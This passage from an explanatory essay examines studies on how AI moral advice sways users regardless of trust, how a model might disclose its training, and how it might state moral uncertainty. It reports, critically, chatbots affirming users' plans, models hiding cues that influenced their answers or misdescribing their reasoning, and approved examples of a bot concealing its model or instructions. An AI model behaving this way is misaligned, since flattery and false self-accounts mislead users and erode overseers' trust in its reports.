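After the two open questions, people who had met the absurd version rated its advice at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, and people who had met the useful version rated theirs at 38.0. This large difference in ratings had no detectable effect on how far the final advice moved them. By the study's estimates, selfish advice shifted answers about 18 points in the selfish direction whichever version people had met. Generous advice shifted them 6 points the other way when it came from the useful adviser and 11 when it came from the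 absurd one. If anything, the absurd adviser had slightly more influence, although the difference could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the absurd adviser may have lost up to about a fifth of its influence, but hardly more.

The sensible final answer may have restored some trust by the time people answered again, since ratings of the absurd version recovered to 0.6 after it. But those ratings remained 30 points below ratings of the useful version, and participants still said they were less willing to follow the absurd version's advice.

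People can take an AI's record into account in other settings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record made an AI more persuasive but had no such effect for human persuaders. The claims in that experiment were true or false, so people could learn something definite from the record. AdviceAI's remarks about potted plants showed that it could talk nonsense, but people still had to judge for themselves whether its advice about the laptop was any good. A user who remembers a bad answer from last week would likewise have to judge whether an apparently sensible one about their mother is any good.

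### Recommendations without reasons

People might ignore the adviser's reputation because they are judging its reasons. This would be the most welcome explanation for anyone who wants users to think for themselves, and Landes and colleagues tested it in their third study. All 663 participants first saw the useful version of AdviceAI. It then recommended the selfish choice in the dilemma they had judged at the start. One group read the earlier advice with its reasons. A second read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. A third read the recommendation with absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

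The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons made no detectable difference. The average shift across the two groups was 8.4 points, which implies roughly 10 points with good reasons. That 3-point advantage could be real but too small for the study to detect. The follow-up by Krügel and colleagues also found no benefit from arguments. ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger persuaded 77% of readers without an argument and 70% with one.

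Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. The results fit that conclusion, but the bare recommendation may also have led participants to reconsider reasons they already had. They knew that the online buyer would pay $100 more, and reading "sell it for more money" may have led them to give that fact more weight, which isn't the same as simply taking the adviser's word. The experiment can't separate this from deference, and the difference would matter to the care-home user, who knows far more about their mother than the participants knew about the uncle.

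The absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points in the opposite direction, towards generosity. The researchers hadn't predicted this in their preregistration and advise caution about it. No group answered twice without advice, so part of either shift could come from reconsidering the question. The 14-point difference between absurd reasons and no reasons is much harder to explain that way.

If the backfire is real, the participants made a mistake. They should ignore a terrible argument for selling to the highest bidder, but it gives them little reason to think the uncle has a stronger claim to the laptop than before, unless the adviser is usually wrong. A care-home user who reads a foolish defence of the move could make the same mistake and become more convinced that the promise binds them, without having learned anything about the promise.

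### People's own accounts of being influenced

Asking users whether a chatbot's advice has influenced them is unreliable. In the original experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answers, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. But when participants were asked what they would have judged without any advice, their answers still differed according to the advice they had read, one of the researchers told the University of Southern Denmark.

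Participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues also gave misleading accounts of how the advice had affected them. Those who read good reasons were more likely than those who read only a recommendation to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't shifted detectably further. They mostly denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer, yet people who read only a recommendation changed theirs.

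Krügel and colleagues think people follow the advice first and justify it afterwards. In their follow-up, some people got reasoned advice from ChatGPT and others got the same advice from a moral adviser. Among those who followed it, the ChatGPT group rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the other group rated the moral adviser's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think people who have followed a chatbot can't justify that by its authority, so they persuade themselves that its argument was good.

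Another possible explanation is that these ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and someone who doubts ChatGPT's authority may follow it only if the argument seems unusually plausible. The researchers say this could happen only if random assignment had failed, but looking only at followers undoes random assignment even if it worked. Wolff found that people who thought the advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions, but it is similarly unclear whether they changed their minds because the advice helped or called it helpful because they had changed their minds.

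### When people trust the machine more

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people trusted the machine more, but this made no significant difference to how much they gave. The trust rating covered honesty, competence, consistently giving one's best answer, and loyalty to the person seeking advice. People who talked to the chatbot also said the advice had changed their minds slightly more, so they may have overestimated its influence.

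This ranking conflicts less with the distrust in the other studies than it seems to. Landes and colleagues gave people the same text under two names, so they measured reactions to the name. Maier and colleagues compared real conversations, in which the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words and the human advisers 65. The human advisers were also other participants rather than a philosopher with a doctorate. About a third of the people they advised wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, but the difference in trust remained when the researchers excluded them. People can dislike the idea of moral advice from a machine and still prefer what the machine writes to a stranger's few lines. In the Ethicist experiment, too, a large majority preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice, but a narrow majority preferred GPT-4's answers when the labels were hidden.

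The chatbot also affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of its conversations, either openly or by building on the plan, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never challenged anyone's plan outright. People rated both chatbot and human advisers as less manipulative when the advisers seemed more sycophantic. An adviser that earns trust this way has little influence on what people do, because it mostly endorses what they were already going to do.

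The result doesn't show that trust has no effect, because even a strong effect would have been hard to detect. Suppose someone planned to give £27 and the chatbot suggested £37, close to its average suggestion. If extra trust raised the weight they gave this advice from 0.3 to 0.5, they would give £2 more. The margin of error on each group's average donation was about £4, and in more than a third of conversations the chatbot never suggested an amount.

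An AI that is trying to raise money can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. People who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity. They also rated the AI as more empathetic and its arguments as stronger, though the researchers point out that high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The AI in the £97 experiment was told only to discuss the donation decision and stay on topic. The different aims probably explain more of the contrast than any difference in how much people trusted the two systems, though it is also easier to give away part of £1 than part of £97.

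A chatbot's manner can also affect trust, depending on the situation. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 mostly young, educated people in China. Participants spent about six minutes discussing personal stress with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave advice on a dilemma in which lives either were or were not at risk.

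A warm style alone didn't make the chatbot seem much more capable of moral feeling, and a competent style alone didn't make it seem much more capable of moral choice. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and feeling to the competent chatbot, particularly when it recommended accepting a harm to prevent a greater one. The care-home decision is serious but not quite life-or-death, so it is hard to say which style the user would prefer. Dolan reports only how people rated the chatbot, not whether either style changed their judgment of the dilemma.

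Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, likewise found that people who thought chatbots more likeable or intelligent also thought them more morally capable. Neither quality is much of a guide to whether a chatbot's moral advice is right, and the 758 respondents only imagined asking for advice.

### Why distrust has so little effect

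Trust and influence may differ partly because a trust rating reflects how someone expects an adviser to perform in general, which matters when they are deciding whom to ask. Once they have the advice, they can react to the advice itself. The AdviceAI results suggest that this reaction is often shallow. People noticed sentient laptops but were about as willing to accept a bare recommendation as one with reasons.

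Krügel and colleagues argue that people find moral dilemmas burdensome and welcome almost any advice that relieves them of the burden. This would explain why opposite recommendations about the footbridge had such large effects, and why removing the arguments made no difference. It would apply to an exhausted carer at least as well as to someone reading about a trolley. But the carer may be harder to sway, because their decision has consequences and their views about the promise are probably firmer than most people's views about trolleys.

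A machine sometimes has less moral influence than a person. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were less likely to follow advice on moral behaviour from an AI supervisor than from a human one. They attribute this to people worrying less about what an AI supervisor would think of them. The gap was smaller when the AI seemed more human. Maier and colleagues also cite work on economic games in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it. In another study they cite, advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty whether it came from a human or an AI.

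The supervisors' advice was about how to behave, and people may behave well partly to avoid disapproval. A judgment about someone else's laptop involves no such pressure. The care-home user has to judge the promise and then act on that judgment. A sister's disapproval might affect what the user does in a way that a chatbot's wouldn't, even if both had the same effect on what the user thinks is right.

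### Replies that lower or raise trust

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people knew about the adviser, and no participant raised a doubt unprompted and then read the chatbot's reply. A doubt that users reach on their own may affect them more than a label does, and someone who asks "Why should I trust a machine's ethics?" may already have decided to ignore the verdict. The closest comparison is the absurd AdviceAI, which still influenced participants who had seen for themselves how bad it could be.

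A chatbot that tells the care-home user "I'm only a language model, and I've never cared for anyone" will probably lose some trust but keep most of its influence if it still gives a verdict. The remark may be worth making because it is true, but it is a poor way to protect the user from a bad verdict. To reduce the chatbot's influence, the developer would have to change the advice, for example by having the chatbot express less confidence or stop recommending either course.

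Trying to win back the user's trust may do little to change what they decide about their mother today, while making them more likely to bring their next question to the chatbot. Whether that is good depends on how reliable the chatbot is, and a warm reply is no evidence of that. The easiest way for a chatbot to seem trustworthy may be to approve of whatever the user already plans to do, as GPT-5.5 usually did in the donation experiment. Such approval gives the user very little advice, even if it reassures them.

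Giving reasons still makes sense, even though they seem to make advice little more persuasive, because the user can examine the reasons and reject them. People who read that squirrels favoured the higher price could see that something was wrong, while people who read only a recommendation had no such warning. However, the experiments tested only ridiculous reasons. Most readers would probably not notice if a plausible claim about how quickly people with dementia settle into a care home were false.

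## Telling the user how the model was trained

A user who asks "Why should I trust a machine's ethics?" wants to know where the advice comes from, and a better argument about the promise doesn't tell them. They can judge for themselves what their mother was afraid of, but they need to learn how the chatbot came to answer as it does before they can judge whether it tends to tell tired carers what they want to hear, or whether someone instructed it to favour care homes. The best argument for disclosure is that the company knows a good deal about this and the user knows almost nothing.

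Telling users about a known slant in the training helps them much more than telling them only that a company trained the model. If they learned that raters had favoured comforting answers, they could give less weight to the chatbot's verdict when it calls something "permissible" and more when it calls something "wrong". Disclosure can also correct false ideas about the process. Users who think OpenAI's staff wrote out verdicts on care homes will look for a company line that doesn't exist. Others won't look for a slant because they think the model's answers come from a neutral calculation.

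### From general facts to specific ones

A ChatGPT model could make its account more specific step by step.

| Subject | What the model could say | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| The general process | "I learned from human writing, and then from ratings of my answers." | Very little about this verdict |
| The published rules | "OpenAI publishes a document on how I should respond, and you can read it." | What the company was aiming for |
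| The people consulted | "OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank sample answers." | How much say outsiders had |
| What is not public | "OpenAI doesn't publish its full training recipe, so I can't show you whether the ratings favoured comforting answers." | Where a hidden slant could be |

The user learns little about a particular chatbot from the general account, because it is true of every major one. Published rules are more informative because they differ between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules of action and contrasts it with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic says it uses the constitution to train in traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. A Claude model that described its training in OpenAI's terms would be wrong, though most users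 wouldn't notice.

A published rule isn't evidence that the model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives reasons why models depart from the rules. Training can lag behind a new edition, it can accidentally teach something the rules forbid, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI repeats in the current edition of the Spec that its models don't yet fully reflect it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

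Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured the gap in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* with 596 short test conversations, each aimed at a particular clause. An automated grader judged 72% of GPT-4o's responses compliant, 87% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's and 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The grader was itself GPT-5 Thinking, so the top score deserves some suspicion. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the clauses aren't weighted by importance or by how often they matter in real use. The conversations were also everyday requests rather than attempts to make the model fail. A model can truthfully tell the user that OpenAI wants it to avoid flattery, but it has much weaker grounds for saying that it does avoid it.

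OpenAI has also said that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user. This is worth telling someone who raises the interest challenge, though it is a statement of intent from the company whose interests are in question.

### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

A user might well ask whether anyone outside the company had a say in the rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants read prompts about principles that OpenAI thought people could reasonably see as subjective, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. They did not review the Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

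On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the responses to identify possible changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

The 80% figure is easy to misuse. It measures agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec's content. The figure probably measures agreement about which of two responses is better, in which case random rankings would score 50%. All the participants could read English, and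 they judged each response without considering wider effects on society. Agreement about sample answers also can't establish whether a promise to a parent must still be kept.

The model could fairly say, "OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank sample answers, found that they mostly agreed with its rules, and made the final decisions itself." It would be false to say, "Four in five people share my values." OpenAI has published the data, so a determined user could check what the model says.

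### Openness and confidentiality in the Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" that August (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. The detailed rules that follow come from the October 2025 edition, so a developer should check their wording against the current edition before relying on it.

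In that edition, OpenAI (2025) asks models to be open about what they know, how sure they are, what they can do and what they have done, especially where this might surprise users or matter a lot to them. Training isn't on the list, but under the same rule, models should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Someone who asks where a verdict came from has shown that this information matters to them, so a model that replies only with more arguments for the move comes close to breaking the rule.

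A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can add instructions that users don't see, which limits what the model can disclose. The model may usually reveal what it is and which model family it belongs to, but it should keep the text of those instructions private and avoid confirming or denying that confidential ones exist. It must not mislead the user by quietly applying instructions, unless the business has explicitly marked them as confidential. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information.

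Suppose a chain of care homes runs the chatbot and has told it, in confidence, to speak well of residential care. That instruction would be the most important fact about why the model answered "permissible", and under the rules the model would withhold it. OpenAI's own examples are nearly as awkward. In one, a business builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to hide this. If a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. In another, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks what it believes, the approved reply argues against affirmative action without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and adds that some kinds of intentional deception violate its usage policies.

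OpenAI promises more for ChatGPT itself. It commits to being transparent with people about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition left the principles containing this commitment unchanged. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. Users therefore have more reason to trust a model's account of where its answers come from in ChatGPT than in an unfamiliar app built on the same model.

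When a user presses the model to take a side, OpenAI wants it to remind them that its response doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's views. That is fair in the care-home case, since OpenAI has no official position on the user's promise. But a user worried about the company's interests could take the reminder as a false claim that OpenAI had no influence on the answer. The model should add that OpenAI's training shaped how it answers, even though nobody there chose this particular verdict.

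### What a model can know about itself

Most of what a model can say about its training, such as that ratings shaped its answers, comes from documents. It learned from text about language models, and it may be able to search the web or read a description that its developer supplies. What it learned in training goes out of date, since much of that text describes its predecessors, and a model trained before October 2026 won't have learned the current Spec. It is better for the model to look up the Spec and link to it than to recite it from memory, which also lets the user check the account.

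No document records whether raters' preference for comforting answers produced this particular verdict. The model could report this reliably only through *introspection*, meaning access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Researchers can test for introspection by comparing a model's reports about itself with another model's predictions about it. If the other model is just as accurate, the self-reports are no evidence of special access.

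The evidence that language models can introspect is mixed. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no evidence of a similar advantage in 21 open models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested introspection more directly, by adding the pattern of internal activity for a particular concept to a Claude model's processing and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Even at the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

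Models are better at describing habits they have learned. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky economic choices that were never labelled as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report those preferences fairly accurately.

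A chatbot trained to reassure people might therefore be able to tell the user that it leans towards reassurance, without having read this anywhere. But the researchers had deliberately trained those habits into their models. Cheng and colleagues found a slant of only about five percentage points in preference data towards answers that validate the user's feelings, and a model might not detect something so slight.

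Models are also bad at knowing what caused a particular answer, which is different from knowing a general habit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the more recent experiments by Blandfort and colleagues, models often denied the influence of cues that had shifted their moral choices, which suggests that the problem persists.

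A model can give a false account of its reasoning without any intent to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, an explanation it had learned from people's writing. A chatbot asked why it called the move permissible could similarly give the reason a thoughtful adviser would give, whether or not that reason produced the verdict.

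The model should claim no more about its training than the documents support. It can accurately say, "Ratings helped train me, and I can't tell whether they affected this answer." It probably doesn't know enough to say "My training didn't influence this" or "I said it because raters like comforting answers."

### Whether disclosure makes people more careful

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether 1,601 Americans would treat advice more cautiously if they knew it came from an AI. Everyone read an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

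The arguments shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the argument was, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. Labels mattered somewhat in the Ethicist experiment by Meincke and colleagues, but people there chose which of two answers was more useful.

What people assume an AI label means may matter more than the label itself. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false. They traced this to people's assumption that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. A user who hears only "I'm an AI" may make similar assumptions, which a short description of the model's training could correct.

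Explaining a process can change how much people trust it, though not always for good reasons. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied students who graded each other's work. An algorithm then adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they read an explanation of how it worked. Still more detail lowered their trust again. The explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. The care-home user who dislikes "permissible" is in much the same position as the disappointed students. This is slightly worrying, because the explanation restored trust without making anyone's grade more accurate.

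These experiments varied a label or described a grading procedure, and describing how a model learned to answer moral questions could have a different effect. But in the moral-advice experiments, the advice's influence hardly depended on trust, so explaining the training will probably change what users think of the chatbot more than what they decide about their mother. The explanation is still worth giving because the user asked for it, it is true, and specific details give the user something to check.

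### Disclosure as reassurance

An explanation can make people feel informed without telling them anything useful. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a program that recommended meals. Some participants received real explanations of the recommendations, some received explanations with no useful content, and some received none. Participants trusted the program about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The study had only 30 participants, so its results are only suggestive, but a chatbot's explanation of how it was trained could also gain users' trust without informing them.

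Every part of the statement "OpenAI trained me on guidelines that people around the world helped to shape" is defensible, but the reference to public input gives the model's moral views extra authority. That input was a survey in which people ranked sample answers, and the company made the decisions. The statement also doesn't help the user judge the model's verdict. To catch this problem, a developer could list the facts that a sceptical user would most want to know and check which ones the model omits. For an OpenAI model, the list would include the unpublished parts of its training, its imperfect compliance with the Spec, and the possibility that it has confidential instructions in other companies' apps.

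The model needn't recite all of them, and a long list would make the one that matters easy to miss. In the care-home case, that is probably the chance that raters preferred comforting answers, because it is a reason to doubt this verdict. But admitting a slant doesn't excuse leaving it in place. In the index fund experiment, people who knew the chatbot belonged to their bank still followed it about as readily as a neutral one.

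### Disclosure that makes the advice sound arbitrary

A model can also disclose its training in a way that undermines its answer. If it tries to be modest by saying "I only say that because of my training," it implies that nothing supports the answer and that it could as easily have given the opposite one. A doctor could truthfully say that she prescribes antibiotics because of her training, but the prescription isn't arbitrary, because her training included the evidence for it. A chatbot's moral training deserves less credit than a doctor's medical training, since there are no clinical trials for contested moral questions, but a model that has learned from centuries of argument about promises isn't guessing either.

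One of OpenAI's examples comes close to this fault. A user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and in OpenAI's approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on "yes". That does no harm when someone only wants the model to pick a side. In the care-home case, presenting the answer as a coin flip would misdescribe it, because the chatbot gave an argument that the user can examine.

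A user who believes the verdict is arbitrary loses a reason to look at that argument. They may also return to their first opinion as though it were less influenced by others, even though their upbringing shaped it. The model can prevent this by saying what its training does and doesn't explain. Training on human writing and ratings explains how it came to answer "permissible", but whether that answer is right still depends on what the promise was meant to protect their mother from.

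If a model's verdict reverses whenever the user rewords the question, the verdict is close to arbitrary. A general remark about training would hide this problem, because the remark is also true of the model's best answers.

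## Stating uncertainty

A model that has explained its training still hasn't told the care-home user how sure it is that the move is permissible. Adding "Of course, I could be wrong" doesn't help much, because it is true of every answer and doesn't show where the mistake might be. The model might misjudge how dangerous the nights are, or it might be right about the danger but misjudge how far a promise binds, or it might be a poor judge of such questions in general.

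### Doubts about the facts, the morals and the judge

Each of these doubts calls for a different sentence, and the user can do something different about each.

| What the model is unsure of | How it could put this | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The facts of the case | "I'm assuming a night carer couldn't make your home safe. If one could, I might answer differently." | Find out |
| What is right, given the facts | "Even with all the facts, thoughtful people disagree about whether this promise still binds you. I lean towards thinking it doesn't." | Think through both views |
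| Its own reliability as a judge | "I may lean towards comforting answers, and I can't tell whether I did so here." | Rely less on the model's word and more on the argument |

*Moral uncertainty* is doubt about what is right, given the facts. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) quotes a definition by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who wrote a book on the subject in 2020. Their definition covers doubts about value as well as about right and wrong, but excludes doubts about the facts. In the care-home case, if the model had full information about what the nights were like, what a carer could do and what the mother feared when she asked for the promise, any remaining doubt would be moral.

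MacAskill and colleagues also propose a rule for acting under this kind of doubt: maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. To compare two options, the model takes how much better or worse one is than the other under each moral view, multiplies that by the probability that the view is correct, and adds the results. Suppose the model assigns 70% to the view that the promise has lapsed, which makes moving the mother 2 units better than keeping her at home, and 30% to the view that the promise still binds, which makes moving her 6 units worse. The total is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so the rule favours keeping the promise even though the model assigns a higher probability to its having lapsed. If the nights are dangerous enough to raise the 2 to a 5, the total is +1.7 and the rule favours the move.

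The units are the weak point, because philosophers have no agreed way to compare one moral view's scores with another's. But the example shows that "I'm 70% sure it's permissible" leaves out how bad a mistake in either direction would be. A model can say in words that the user might break a promise that still matters, or that the mother might get badly hurt one night.

Some proposals put all uncertainty on a single scale. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) proposes that a system give a full answer with a disclaimer when uncertainty is low, a partial answer with a reference when it is medium, and a warning and a referral when it is high. This suits questions of medical fact better than questions about a promise. "Medium" could mean that the model knows little about night carers, or that it knows plenty about them but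 the moral question is hard. A reference helps mainly when the model lacks information about carers.

### Calibration and the missing answer key

When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A forecaster whose percentages match what happens in this way is *calibrated*. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, belongs to the person taking the advice.)

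In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into groups by confidence. For each group they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 45 (75%) right, and is 60% confident in another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

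Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. So Steyvers and colleagues also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5.

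Both measures need someone to mark the answers right or wrong, but nobody can take a hundred verdicts that a model gave at 70% on contested moral questions and count how many were right. The number can still describe how strongly the model leans, and a researcher can test whether it is coherent. A model that gives 70% to "permissible" should give 30% to "wrong" when asked the question the other way round. But a coherent number can still be far too high, and a user who hears "70%" will probably think of a weather forecast, which has a track record.

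The confidence levels that models state can also be unreliable on questions with known correct answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% across tasks, however good or bad their explanations were.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Developers can measure other things in place of correctness, such as stability, as long as nobody mistakes the results for the chance of being right. If a developer puts the care-home question in 20 equivalent wordings and the model answers "permissible" to 14 of them, the verdict is 70% stable, but that doesn't make it 70% likely to be right. The model was right 14 times if the move is permissible and 6 times if it is wrong, and the count doesn't show which is the case. A model with a fixed prejudice would give the same answer to all 20 wordings, whether or not that answer was right.

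Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones, because a model whose answers split 14 to 6 across twenty wordings of a question should not say "clearly permissible". Twenty wordings is also a small sample, and another twenty could easily split 11 to 9 or 17 to 3.

A developer could instead read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) did this for 32 open models, with 9,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Confidence varied more from model to model than from one kind of dilemma to another. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models were not, whatever the dilemma. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are much less decided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions, so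 a model's confidence is a poor guide to how hard a question is.

Kwon and colleagues then made the models less certain by randomly switching off some of the connections they use to relate words. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the 32 models came closer to average human preferences, though those preferences may be wrong.

The spread of human opinion is easier to explain to a user. "A third of people in a survey would keep the promise" is a factual claim, but a model can make it only if somebody has done the survey. The result would also depend on whom the researchers asked, since people who live in care homes might well see the promise differently from people with ageing parents. Majority support doesn't make an answer right either, since large majorities have approved of things that hardly anyone now defends. But the spread can show that a question is contested, which is enough to justify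 saying "thoughtful people disagree".

A model could also check whether the main moral theories agree. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would probably favour the move if the nights are dangerous. A Kantian might hold the user to their promise, or might think it never covered this situation. Agreement among such different theories would be somewhat reassuring. But the tally depends on how finely one divides the theories, because counting two versions of consequentialism gives that side two votes. Philosophers also tend to revise theories that give shocking answers in familiar cases, which produces some of the agreement on those cases. And when a single model works out what every theory implies, a slant towards comforting answers can affect all the results.

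### How often models hesitate

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a choice where hesitation seems reasonable. Two patients need the only available kidney, and they differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Over 14 pairs of patients, 17.31% of people's choices went against the majority. Each model answered the whole set 60 times, and the models went against their own usual choice only 0.24% to 6.19% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the human figure measures disagreement between people, who can disagree without any of them feeling unsure, while each model was compared only with itself.

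The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin, which is a better test of individual doubt. People used it across most of the pairs, but models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. The models stayed decisive when the researchers replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Some people may have chosen the coin because they firmly believed a lottery was fair, so the human figure probably overstates their doubt.

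Models that answered decisively weren't always consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely changed its choice when the same prompt was repeated, but reversing the order of the patients' descriptions changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference. A developer who tests stability by repeating one prompt could badly overestimate the stability of a model like Haiku.

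Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach four open models to hesitate by training them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were coin flips. The models began to express indecision often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person hadn't hesitated. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had. These models are now old, but the result suggests that if developers simply reward hedging, a model may learn how often to hedge without learning when.

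Models can also say a choice is difficult when the difficulty makes no difference to what they choose. *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025) tested versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek on choices between two things people hold sacred, such as worker safety and environmental protection. The models rated these choices as very difficult, then picked the same option almost every time, usually the one that put human safety first. In the Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), Kidd compares them to a politician who pretends to agonise and then does the predictable thing.

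That may be too harsh, because a decision can be difficult even when there is no doubt about it. A parent who reports a violent son to the police may find it agonising and still be certain it is right. So making the same choice every time doesn't prove that the difficulty was fake. But it does mean that a user shouldn't take "this is a very hard question" to mean "I could easily have answered the other way". In the care-home case, the model should distinguish "this is a painful decision" from "I'm not sure it's the right one".

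A model can also leave doubt out of its reasoning. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) identifies two faults in ordinary step-by-step reasoning about moral dilemmas: suppressing uncertainty and naming at most one person with a stake in the outcome. These faults may well be connected, because a model that thinks only about the mother's safety, and forgets what she wanted and how the nights are affecting the user, has little to be unsure about.

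*Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened carer might therefore learn less about the model's uncertainty than someone asking out of curiosity.

### What hedges do to readers

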